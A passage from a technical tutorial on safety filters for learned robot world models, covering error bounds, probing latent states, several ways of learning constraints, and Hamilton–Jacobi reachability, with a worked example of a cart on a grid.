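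The formula is a worst-case bound. It assumes that every step adds the largest possible error in the direction the model magnifies most. In practice, errors partly cancel, and the real error after ten steps can be far smaller than the bound. A planner that exploits the model's mistakes can increase the error again.

An engineer can rarely compute the bound exactly, because e and L have to be true maxima. The average error on held-out recordings underestimates e. The derivatives of f at recorded states give only a lower limit for L.

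A small L isn't always right either. In the toy bag, the stir halves at each step, so L is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2e, however long the horizon. But when a real bag is about to tip, a few millimetres determine whether it falls. A model with a small L would be wrong here because the bag itself magnifies small differences.

A collapsed model satisfies the bound with e = 0 and L = 0. The bound only compares predictions with the encoder's output, so it can hold even if the encoder has left out a fact that safety depends on.

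### When the latent state lacks the deciding fact

If a safe situation and one that is about to end in a violation have the same latent state z, the failure classifier, the calculation of the unsafe set and the planner will each give the same answer for both, however well they are trained, because they all take z as their input. If the sensor readings are identical too, more recordings of the same kind won't help. An alarm that compares several models may also fail to go off, because all the models receive the same readings.

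Kim and colleagues tested this on a Franka Research 3 arm holding an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, over a plate. The arm had to avoid spilling any rice. A wrist camera recorded images, and a touch sensor on one finger recorded how the bottle pressed against it. The log had 650 runs of pouring and tilting, half of them with an empty bottle. A run counted as a violation once more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. The camera images could show a spill after it happened, but because the bottle was opaque, they could not show beforehand whether it held any rice. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap.

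One world model learned from images alone and another from images and touch. A separate controller, trained to pour, proposed 16 motor commands at a time, and each world model predicted what would follow. A classifier gave every predicted frame a probability of spilling, and the highest of these was taken as the probability for the whole sequence.

Kim and colleagues first let the arm pour from a filled bottle 50 times without intervening. The image-only model had predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the command sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one.

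These 50 spills then served as calibration data for a safety filter. The target was for the filter to let through at most 12% of the sequences that would cause a spill. Conformal prediction turns this target into a threshold, here the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted spill probabilities. If a new sequence's predicted probability is below the threshold, the arm carries out the first half of the sequence and then plans again. Otherwise the arm holds still. The threshold was 0.02 for the image-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

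| Pours that went ahead | Image-only model | Model with touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bottle | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Empty bottle | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both filters allowed 14% of pours with a filled bottle, close to the target. The image-only filter allowed 18% with an empty bottle, so its decisions hardly depended on whether the bottle contained rice. Its model gave many real spills a very low probability, so the threshold had to fall to 0.02 to catch enough of them, and at that level the filter also stopped most harmless pours. Calibration made the filter more cautious but changed only the threshold, so the model still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. The touch sensor supplied some of the missing information, but the filter that used it still stopped 40% of the harmless pours.

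With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the filled bottle is 6% to 27%, so the test can't confirm the 12% target precisely. The target also applies only to new runs that resemble the calibration runs. Caution worked only because the robot could safely hold still with a bottle of rice.

In a second experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72 °C, so holding still was unsafe. Colour images don't reliably show whether wax has passed that temperature, so the latent state could fail to reflect a violation even while it was happening. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap. They trained one safety filter in a world model that received only colour images and another in a model that also received infrared images. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the colour-only filter did so in 3 of 20.

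A simulated version shows how such a failure can arise. A vehicle starts on a hot area, and its colour image shows burn marks only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area because staying there looked safe in the model's latent space. The vehicle overheated without any visible burn.

A partial remedy is to use infrared images only in training, so that the finished robot needs no extra sensor. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the filter with infrared input and at much more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not estimate how hot the wax was.

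### Checks on the world model alone

An engineer can look for these faults before training anything else. The easiest check is a probe, a small network trained to predict a known quantity from frozen latent states. The engineer picks quantities that matter for safety, such as the bag's tilt, its speed or the weight of its contents, and tests the probe on held-out runs.

On Push-T, Maes and colleagues used linear probes to read the block's position and angle from LeWorldModel's latent states. The probes' estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.99 for position and 0.90 for angle. They also trained a decoder afterwards to turn predicted latent states into pictures. On a task with an arm and a cube, the pictures kept the overall scene but lost fine details such as the gripper's angle. If a similar model lost that detail in the bag task, it could miss a spill.

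Overall accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe that detects the violation itself. In Kim and colleagues' study, a probe classified 87% of the wax images correctly from colour alone, but the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe frames was only 63%. They recommend estimating mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the safety label that the observation removes. The estimate was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

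A high probe score on current frames is weak evidence that the model can forecast violations. For the rice bottle, the probe on colour images was 99% accurate, yet the image-only model gave most real spills a low probability in advance. To check forecasts, the engineer needs an open-loop test. The model receives a few real frames and the recorded actions, then predicts the rest without further images. The engineer compares the predicted violations with the recorded ones.

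Averages can mislead here too. When Kim and colleagues ran this test over 16 steps, the two rice models had almost the same F1 score (0.988 and 0.991), a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. But when the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. The overall score probably hid this difference because many test windows were easy, with no spill at all or with rice already on the plate. The F1 score also treated "safe" as the class to detect. The image-only wax model scored 0.90 on that basis, but recalculating its score from the published error rates with violations as the class to detect gives 0.50.

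The engineer should therefore pick held-out windows that begin before a violation and end after it, and count how many the model misses. This takes many recorded violations, because even if the model misses none of 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Another useful check is whether the model distinguishes between actions. Qiao and colleagues compared the predicted and real effects of different actions from the same starting state. In Two-Room, the rank correlation was only 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for their modified version. On a physical robot, this test requires returning to the same starting position before each action, so it may be practical for only a few starting positions.

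The most direct test for a fact the camera can't show, such as whether a bottle is full, is to run the same motion with a full bottle and then an empty one. If the model predicts the same spill probability for both, it has no information about the contents. The engineer then has to add a sensor, include earlier images in which someone fills the bottle, or have the robot treat every bottle as full.

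## Learning the constraint, and how much labelling it saves

The encoder and the transition model predict what will happen, but not which outcomes the safety rule forbids. The engineer therefore trains the constraint network, whose negative scores mark the failure set. Depending on the method, a person may have to label single frames, label whole runs, demonstrate the task safely, or state the rule in a sentence or a picture. Methods that need less input from the person rely on more assumptions.

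### Labels on single frames

Let y be 1 for a clean frame of the bag task and −1 for one that people marked as a spill, and let ℓ(z) be the network's score for the latent state z. A common loss for training such a classifier is the hinge loss,

max(0, m − y ℓ(z)),

where m is a positive number called the margin. With m = 1, a clean frame that scores 1.4 adds nothing to the loss, a clean frame that scores 0.3 adds 0.7, and a spill frame that scores 0.3 adds 1.3. Raising a clean frame's score from 1.4 to 5 doesn't lower the loss any further, so training concentrates on frames that are on the wrong side or barely on the right one.

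Without the margin, a network that outputs 0 for every frame would have zero loss. So would one that outputs 0.001 for clean frames and −0.001 for spills, but a tiny error in the latent state could change how it classifies a frame.

The margin is measured in units of score, not in centimetres or latent distance. Suppose the score changes by at most 5 per unit of latent distance. In the earlier example with L = 1.2, the forecast could be off by 0.26 after ten steps. If the predicted state scores 1, the real state could then score as low as 1 − 5 × 0.26 = −0.3, which is a violation. If the score changes faster than that, a margin of 1 protects only against even smaller forecast errors.

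Because violations are rare, the engineer should average the loss over clean frames and violations separately, then add the two averages. If a network gives every frame a score of 1, its loss is 2 on each violation and 0 on each clean frame. When 0.3% of the frames are violations, a single average over all frames is only 0.006, while the sum of the separate averages is 2.

The labels cover only the failure set. To label the rest of the unsafe set, a person would have to guess when a spill had become unavoidable.

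### Missed hazards and false alarms

A classifier can miss a violation or flag a harmless state. Suppose a log has 100,000 frames, 300 of them violations, and a classifier produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 270 | 30 |
| Harmless | 1,994 | 97,706 |

The classifier finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless frames. Its accuracy is 98.0%, lower than the 99.7% of a classifier that never flags anything and so finds no violations. The average of the accuracies on the two classes is a fairer measure, at 94% for the first classifier and 50% for the second. Even so, only 12% of the frames the first classifier flags are violations.

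Which classifier is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a missed hazard costs k times as much as a false alarm, the classifier in the table costs 30k + 1,994 and the one that never flags anything costs 300k. The first is cheaper as soon as k exceeds 7.4, and few people would value a broken robot at only seven needless detours. The same reasoning gives a rule for single frames. If p is the probability of a violation, ignoring the frame costs pk on average and flagging it costs 1 − p, so the system should flag whenever p is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 99, that means flagging anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. (A hinge score isn't a probability, so the engineer first has to convert it using held-out examples.)

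A planner makes missed hazards worse. If one lies on a shortcut, the planner will choose that route repeatedly, however rarely the hazard appears in the log. False alarms are less harmful, but enough of them leave the planner without any acceptable plan, and stopping may itself be dangerous, as with the pan of wax on the hotplate.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If people wrongly mark 1% of the harmless frames in this log as violations, they add 997 false examples to the 300 real ones, so more than three quarters of the frames labelled as violations are harmless.

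### A measured distance to the hazard

If a sensor can measure the distance d to the nearest hazard, the network can learn to predict d by minimising (ℓ(z) − d)², as in Younger's planner. The score is then in units of distance. A frame label marks a robot as equally safe whether it is 5 cm or 2 m from an obstacle, but a distance distinguishes the two cases, and the planner can use it to find which direction leads away from danger.

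The squared error penalises a 5 cm mistake equally at every distance from an obstacle. The mistake is harmless at two metres, but at 3 cm it can make a collision state look safe. Younger counteracts this by giving extra weight to records near a hazard.

No such sensor exists for many rules, including the one about the bag. Xue, Yuan and colleagues, whose method is described later, use a yes-or-no violation signal because a continuous one is often unavailable.

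### Whole runs marked as undesirable

Sometimes people know that a run went badly but not when. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains a cost model from such runs. It uses a small set of "non-preferred" runs, which achieve the task but violate the constraints heavily, and a large unlabelled mix of safe and unsafe runs. Individual steps have no cost or reward labels.

The cost model gives every state and action a cost between 0 and 1. Let C(τ) be the discounted sum of these costs over a run τ. For a marked run N and an unmarked run U, the model's probability that N is the worse one is

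exp C(N) / (exp C(N) + exp C(U)).

Training raises this probability. If the sums are 3 and 1, it is 0.88. If they are equal, it is 0.5.

Comparing many pairs indicates which moments were bad. Ordinary driving appears in both sets, so raising its cost raises both sums about equally and hardly changes the probability. Raising the cost of crossing a hazard mainly raises the sum of the marked runs. A second loss term gives neighbouring steps of the same run similar internal representations, which lowered the cost of the resulting policies on most tasks.

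This comparison picks up any feature that is more common in marked runs, whether or not it is the violation. If all the marked runs come from one badly lit room, the model may learn to treat poor light as unsafe. Some unmarked runs are as bad as the marked ones, and the method works only because the unmarked runs are better on average.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three in which a point robot navigates around hazards. The learned policies imitated the unmarked runs but avoided actions with a high predicted cost. The policies' true cost, averaged over the tasks, was nearly 2.8 times lower than the best competing method's and close to that of an algorithm trained with the true costs and rewards. The predicted total cost of a run matched the true total well on three tasks and only partly on the other three.

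On one navigation task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of marked runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and safety gradually got worse. It also got worse as they replaced more of the marked runs with random ones, though with 20% replaced, OSIL still did better than the methods it was compared with. In two tasks where the marked runs were both unsafe and unsuccessful, none of the tested algorithms, including OSIL, learned a safe policy. People who mark bad runs would therefore have to leave out runs in which the robot also failed at its task, although incident logs normally include them.

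OSIL's costs rank behaviour from better to worse, but its training also doesn't set the cost at which a state becomes a violation. To use OSIL in a planner, the engineer would need some labelled frames to set that threshold.

### Safe demonstrations only

Inverse constraint learning starts from runs with no violations. It assumes that the demonstrator was trying to earn a high reward, so if the demonstrator repeatedly passed up a more rewarding route, something on that route was probably forbidden.

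Suppose a person steers a robot from its dock to a workbench and loses 1 point for each metre travelled. The direct route is 4 m long and the detour is 7 m. The person takes the detour every time, losing 3 more points than on the direct route. A perfect demonstrator would do this only if the direct route contained at least one forbidden state.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves this for the general case. If the more rewarding alternative were permitted throughout, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way and earned more than the demonstrated run did. This contradicts the assumption that the demonstrated run was the best one. The proof requires a perfect demonstrator, an exact model of the robot's movements and the exact value of every possible continuation.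 If a person takes the detour out of habit, the demonstrator is not perfect, and the method then forbids a harmless corridor.

Even a perfect demonstrator doesn't reveal where on the direct route the hazard is. If a run to a different goal covers the first 2 m of the direct route, those 2 m are permitted. The hazard must then be in the remaining 2 m, but it could be a 20 cm drain cover or the whole stretch.

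The inference also depends on knowing the reward. Perhaps 3 m of the direct route has a rough floor, and the person counts each rough metre as an extra 1.5 points. The direct route then totals 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 points, so the detour is the better choice even without a prohibition. The demonstrations look the same whether the direct route is prohibited or merely rough, so repeating them cannot show which is true. If the learner wrongly infers that the person merely dislikes the direct route, the robot will avoid it only while an alternative with fewer points exists. Once someone blocks the detour and the next-best route totals 10 points, the robot will drive through the hazard.

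Knowing the reward doesn't help the robot learn about a hazard that the person had no reason to go near. For example, a third route might be 9 m long and pass an open stairwell. The person won't take it whether or not it is forbidden, because the 7 m detour is shorter. The robot therefore can't learn from the demonstrations whether the stairwell is forbidden, and this becomes dangerous when it gets a new goal for which that route is the shortest.

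Different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, as Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The usual choice is the smallest such set. For a safety rule this is the riskier convention, because it permits everything that the demonstrations do not require it to forbid, including the stairwell. Forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated avoids this risk but makes the robot very conservative. Papadopoulos and Vouros look for a compromise by estimating how likely each state is to be among the demonstrated ones and keeping the expected value of unfamiliar states below that of similar familiar ones. However, their method needs observed rewards and new interaction with the environment, so it does not fit a purely offline project.

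### Using the conditions for an optimum

Zhang and colleagues' method, CF-KKT, gets more out of each demonstration by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best permitted solution of a constrained problem under mild technical assumptions. A one-dimensional case shows the principle. A robot's reward at position x is −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and an unknown rule forbids positions beyond b. In symbols, c(x) = x − b must not be positive. At the best permitted position, there is a number λ ≥ 0 for which

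r′(x) = λ c′(x) and λ c(x) = 0.

Suppose the demonstrator stops at x = 2. The reward is still rising there with a slope of 2, and c′ is 1, so λ must be 2. Since λ is not zero, c(2) must be zero, so the boundary is at b = 2. If the demonstrator stops at 3 instead, the slope of the reward is zero. Then λ can be zero too, and any b of 3 or more fits, as in the stairwell problem.

When the engineer knows the form of the rule and only one number is missing, a single demonstration can be enough. Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration each to recover a position limit of −2.98 for a simulated running robot (the true value was −3) and the exact size of an obstacle for a quadcopter. For a four-legged robot, the estimate was −2.05 instead of −3, which is stricter than the true limit.

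If the form of c is unknown, a neural network has to represent it. CF-KKT trains a transition model on the demonstrations, then applies the conditions to each recorded step separately, because a version covering whole runs was numerically unstable. These conditions concern only demonstrated states. To learn about other states, the program randomly varies the actions in 24-step pieces of the demonstrations and predicts the results with the model. It keeps a variation if its predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come, exceeds that of the demonstrated actions. The demonstrator apparently passed up a better option, so the program treats the variation as forbidden. A squared hinge loss then pushes the average of c along the variation above a margin.

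Zhang and colleagues checked these invented examples against the simulator's true rules and found that at least 92% of them contained a real violation on every task. The tasks suit the method, though, because two of them limit the robot's forward speed while also rewarding it, so the reward directly encourages violations.

On five simulated walking and running tasks, CF-KKT's policies had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those of ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also learns from a second log of possibly unsafe runs. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Its last column comes from an additional test in which a network had to learn the reward from recorded values.

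| Robot and rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, reward known | CF-KKT, reward learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

Results varied so much between the ten training runs that the smallest improvement, on HalfCheetah, could be due to chance. On the joint-speed and Hopper tasks, CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE. On the other three tasks, it improved safety but earned less reward. With the Ant speed limit, for example, the average reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

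The last column shows how much the method depends on the reward. With a learned reward, CF-KKT had more violations than ICSDICE on two of the five tasks. The network predicted reward values, but the KKT conditions use slopes, which a network can get wrong even when it matches the values well. Training it to match both values and slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, but that requires the true reward formula.

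The learned constraints are also less accurate than the violation counts suggest. On the Hopper and joint-speed tasks, the constraint scored a forbidden state higher than a permitted one in only about 60% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On all five tasks it rejected more of the test data than the true rule did, and some of the safety probably comes from this general strictness.

A constraint that rejects too many safe steps can stop the robot from making progress or even cause real violations. In another test, a constraint trained only on the invented violations rejected every transition in the suboptimal log. On two tasks, the resulting policies had no violations but earned no reward, because the robot made no progress. On the joint-speed task, they had 163 violating steps per episode, over ten times as many as with the full method. The constraint selects which recorded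 steps the policy learns from, so rejecting nearly all of them leaves the policy with little to learn from.

### A rule in words when violations are missing

A log may contain no violations because somebody always stopped the robot in time. The last frame before an intervention then looks safe, even if the robot was about to collide. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule written in ordinary language to make up for the missing violations.

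The PROCO method gives a large language model a description of the task, the meaning of each state variable and the safety rule. It instructs the model to write a program that marks states as safe or unsafe, and to make the program stricter than the rule requires. PROCO then tests the program on up to 100 recorded violations, and the program must catch them all. The share of safe records it flags as unsafe must also lie within a chosen range. If the program fails either test, PROCO returns the results to the language model, which tries again.

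PROCO then uses a world model to generate the missing violations. The model starts from recorded states and predicts a few steps ahead under slightly randomised actions, and PROCO keeps the predictions in which the program detects a violation. It helps that the program is strict, because the model reaches a flagged state in fewer steps and has less chance to make errors.

Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the logs of 17 simulated tasks and added PROCO to three existing algorithms. They counted a policy as safe if its cost averaged at most 10 per episode, which is lenient for a rule that is supposed to allow no violations.

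| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | With PROCO | Average reward without PROCO | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

LSPC, a method by Koirala and colleagues, first learns a conservative policy. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the log and 1 is the highest. They fell steeply, but not all of the loss is due to false alarms, because the earlier rewards came partly from breaking the rules.

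Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's safety classifications with those of FISOR trained on many violations. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when FISOR classified it as unsafe, so nearly all the disagreements were false alarms, which for most robots are preferable to missed hazards.

Even if a fixed program catches all 100 violations in the check, and the examples are independent, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure is too optimistic here because the language model may revise the program until it passes the same 100 examples. The choice of language model also affected safety, which was lower with DeepSeek R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

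A program written this way needs variables with known meanings, such as a speed or a lidar reading. The 192 numbers in a latent state learned from images don't have known meanings, so PROCO can't be applied directly to the bag of sweets. As a next step, Xue and colleagues suggest models that process both images and text.

### A rule given as a picture

Sometimes the rule changes after training. A robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of the left corner one day and push them into it the next. With ordinary frame labels, the engineer would have to train a new classifier for each rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply one picture of the outcome to avoid.

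The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the system measures how similar the current latent state is to it. Similarity between raw latent states works badly because they also describe the arm, the lighting and everything else in view. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small additional network, the projector, on pairs of images with a known similarity. In their simulated driving task, two images with the car at a distance of d metres have the target similarity

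s = 1 − d²/√2, but never less than −1.

This gives 1 for the same position, 0.82 at half a metre and 0.29 at one metre, so a failure set with a radius of half a metre needs a threshold near 0.82. They set the threshold with conformal prediction on held-out pairs of images that people or the simulator labelled as similar enough to count as the same failure.

Agrawal and colleagues then computed the unsafe set for 50 pictures and compared each with the true one. AnySafe missed 8.2% of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the safe ones. A filter with a classifier trained for a single fixed rule missed 4.1% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. Without the projector, AnySafe missed 48% of the unsafe states. The paper lists missed unsafe states as "false positives", and the published precision only fits if "safe" is the positive class. A reader could mistake that column for false alarms, which are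 the less dangerous error.

When a Franka arm swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe kept them out of the forbidden region more reliably than three filters trained for fixed regions. It also detected a region between two of the trained ones, which none of the fixed filters did.

The user can specify where objects must not go, but not other kinds of failure. The projector learned similarity from object positions, so from a picture of a broken cup it would capture where the cup is but not that the cup is broken. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claim to pictures like those in the training data.

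### Who supplied the labels

| Method | What it needs | Amount in the experiment | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame classifier (bag) | Marks on frames with a spill | 1,300 runs to check | People |
| Distance regression (Younger) | A distance at every step | The whole log | The simulated robot's lidar |
| OSIL | Runs marked as bad | 50 per task | The simulator's recorded cost |
| CF-KKT (walking robots) | Safe, near-optimal runs and the reward formula | 50 runs per task | Experts that obeyed the hidden rule |
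| PROCO | A rule in words and some violations | 100 violations per task | The simulator's recorded cost |
| AnySafe (sweeping) | Object positions, then one picture per rule | 300 runs and 4,000 images | Pixel coordinates of the objects |

Burnwal and colleagues drew OSIL's 50 marked runs at random from the 30% with the highest total cost, which they knew because the simulator had recorded every violation. Finding such runs would take more work on a real robot. If 30% of the log qualifies, someone would have to watch about 167 runs to find 50, which is 4.6 hours of video at 100 seconds per run. OSIL does save labelling work when the bad runs are already marked, for example by a damage report or a traffic fine.

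CF-KKT needs no violation labels to learn its constraint, but the demonstrators had to know the rule. In one set of maze tests, the demonstrations came from a route planner that used a map of the obstacles. With human demonstrators, someone has to make sure that all 50 runs are safe and close to optimal, and someone has to write down the reward. The last stage of the walking experiments also trained the final policy on transitions that the learned constraint allowed, selected from the 200,000 collected by possibly unsafe policies. Learning the constraint itself didn't require these transitions.

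PROCO relied on hidden information, the simulator's cost, in two ways. Xue and colleagues used it to identify the 100 violations for the check and to choose which records to delete to make the rest of the log safe. To produce a real log without violations, people would have to watch the robot and intervene, which is also work, even if it isn't called labelling.

AnySafe needs position labels, which are more detailed than the yes-or-no labels a frame classifier needs. For chocolates on a plain table, a simple tracking program could supply the positions. The extra labelling is worthwhile only if the robot will face many different rules, because once that is done, each new rule takes one picture.

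Labelling frames may take less time than is often assumed. Spilled sweets stay on the table, so one mark at the first bad frame labels the rest of the run. If checking a run and placing that mark takes 20 seconds, all 1,300 runs take about seven hours. Runs in which a robot enters and leaves forbidden areas many times need far more marks. But for a rule like the one about the bag, spending a day on labelling is better than relying on assumptions about a demonstrator's reward.

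All of these methods still need labels for testing. Burnwal, Zhang, Xue and their colleagues could count violations because the simulator reported them. On a real robot, people have to label held-out violations to measure how many the learned constraint misses.

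## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

A cart is 1 m from a wall and rolls towards it at 3 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s², so it needs 3²/(2 × 4) = 1.125 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from now on, it will hit the wall at 1 m/s. The cart hasn't touched anything yet, so its state is outside the failure set, and a classifier trained on labelled frames scores it as safe. But the state is in the unsafe set, because the collision can no longer be avoided.

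The boundary of the unsafe set has to depend on speed. A fixed margin around the wall would have to be 1.125 m wide to protect a cart moving at 3 m/s, but that would needlessly keep a cart moving at 0.5 m/s away from the wall, since it can stop within about 3 cm. For a bag of sweets, the boundary also depends on how the sweets are moving inside.

### Working backwards from a failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing the unsafe set. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is a violation and zero or positive otherwise. For the cart, ℓ can be the distance to the wall, with positions beyond the wall counted as negative. The method then looks for the value V(s), the smallest margin the robot will have at any time from now on if it acts as well as it can. This value satisfies the safety Bellman equation

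V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. The smallest margin is either the present one or one that comes later. The robot can influence only the later ones, so it takes the action that leads to the next state with the highest value.

If V(s) is negative, every sequence of actions eventually leads to a violation, so s is in the unsafe set. If V(s) is zero or positive, the robot can stay out of the failure set by always taking the maximising action. The calculation therefore gives both the unsafe set and a policy for avoiding it. For the cart, V is 1 − 1.125 = −0.125 m, because without the wall the cart would stop 12.5 cm past the wall's position.

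V is a minimum rather than the sum of rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning, so a hundred good steps can't outweigh one collision.

### Three backups by hand

We can solve the equation by hand on a small grid. Suppose the cart has 0 to 6 free cells in front of it and a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, it moves at its current speed, then changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. The margin is the number of free cells. If the cart crashes, its margin becomes −1 and stays there.

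The calculation starts with V = ℓ. A backup puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation and stores the results as the new values. The table shows some of the states.

| Free cells, speed | Start | Backup 1 | Backup 2 | Backup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, speed 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, speed 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, speed 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, speed 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
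| 3, speed 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, speed 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, speed 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the cart has five free cells and speed 3, its next move leaves two free cells, and the best it can do is brake to speed 2. The state "2, speed 2" starts with a value of 2, so the first backup gives min{5, 2} = 2. After that backup, "2, speed 2" has a value of 0, so the second backup gives 0. After the second backup, "2, speed 2" has a value of −1, because the cart would go on to "0, speed 1" and hit the wall on the following move. The third backup then gives −1.

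A fourth backup changes nothing. The cart needs six free cells at speed 3, three at speed 2 and one at speed 1. Of the 28 states without a crash, 10 are in the unsafe set.

### Making the equation learnable

With 100 values per dimension, a table needs a million entries for a state of three numbers and 10¹⁴ for a state of seven. A latent state has hundreds, so a neural network has to approximate V. (Some planners avoid computing V and rely on safe sets built from past successes.)

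The equation as it stands is unsuitable for training because it has more than one solution. On the grid, V = −1 everywhere also satisfies it, since the smaller of any margin and −1 is −1. A network that rated every state as unsafe would have no error to correct. The usual remedy is a discounted form,

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

with γ slightly below 1. This has only one solution, and each backup shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network wrongly gives −1 to a parked cart with six free cells. One backup raises this to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3, and further backups bring it towards the correct value of 6.

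The discounted value is never lower than the true one, so any error from discounting makes a state look safer than it is. For example, the cart with five free cells and speed 3 is certain to crash. Its discounted value is −0.05 with γ = 0.9, but with γ = 0.8 it is +0.81, which would wrongly class the state as safe. Nakamura and colleagues used γ = 0.9999.

Motor commands vary continuously, so no program can try them all. Instead, a second network, the recovery policy, learns to pick a good one, and V then describes what this policy can achieve. Nath and colleagues describe the value in one of their comparison filters as an estimate of whether the learned policy can recover. If the policy brakes badly, the estimate will classify some states as unsafe even though failure can still be avoided from them.

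### Latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues solved the discounted equation inside a world model, replacing s with the latent state, ℓ with the failure classifier's score, and f with the transition model.

The first test used a task with a known exact solution. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s, can go straight or turn left or right, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. It can't stop, and its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so a collision can become unavoidable well before contact. The log had 2,000 runs of random driving, each with up to 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, for at most 2.8 hours in total. Each record contained an image and the car's heading, and the simulator supplied the labels.

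To learn V, the program drove the car only in the world model. It started each imagined run from a recorded observation, because an arbitrary latent vector may not correspond to any real scene. It ended each run after 25 steps so the predictions would not drift too far from the data.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the result with the exact solution on a fine grid and with a second filter that learned from the car's true position and the true equations of motion. The error rates in the table are calculated from the proportions they published.

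| | Filter using images | Filter using the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states missed | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states flagged | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Avoidable collisions avoided | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The F1 score treats "safe" as the class to detect, so it does not reflect the image filter's lower miss rate. The filter's recovery policy was slightly worse, though, and hit the obstacle from 10 of the 250 starting states where the exact solution avoids it.

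Gaps in the training data made the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid failure.

In one recorded run of the simulated block task, the arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier flagged only the last frame, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V gave an earlier warning, becoming negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 tests, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. At its strictest setting, a filter based on the expected risk of a violation had fallen blocks in 22% of runs but left 70% unfinished.

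For the real bag, one of the researchers marked the first spill frame in all 1,300 runs, which took about 2.5 hours. To get a controller that spills reliably, the team trained an imitation policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the other emptied 24% of the bag.

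A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but 15 lifts are too few to estimate the remaining spill rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without it.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded unsafe lift with unfamiliar bags. The filter prevented a spill with bags of the same brand in other colours, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one case it intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suspect that the pretrained encoder represented the new bags similarly to the soft bag, while the transition model had learned only how the soft bag moves. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with robots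 that leave the range of their data.

Even a perfect solution of the latent equation would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot will "try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world".

### Barrier functions

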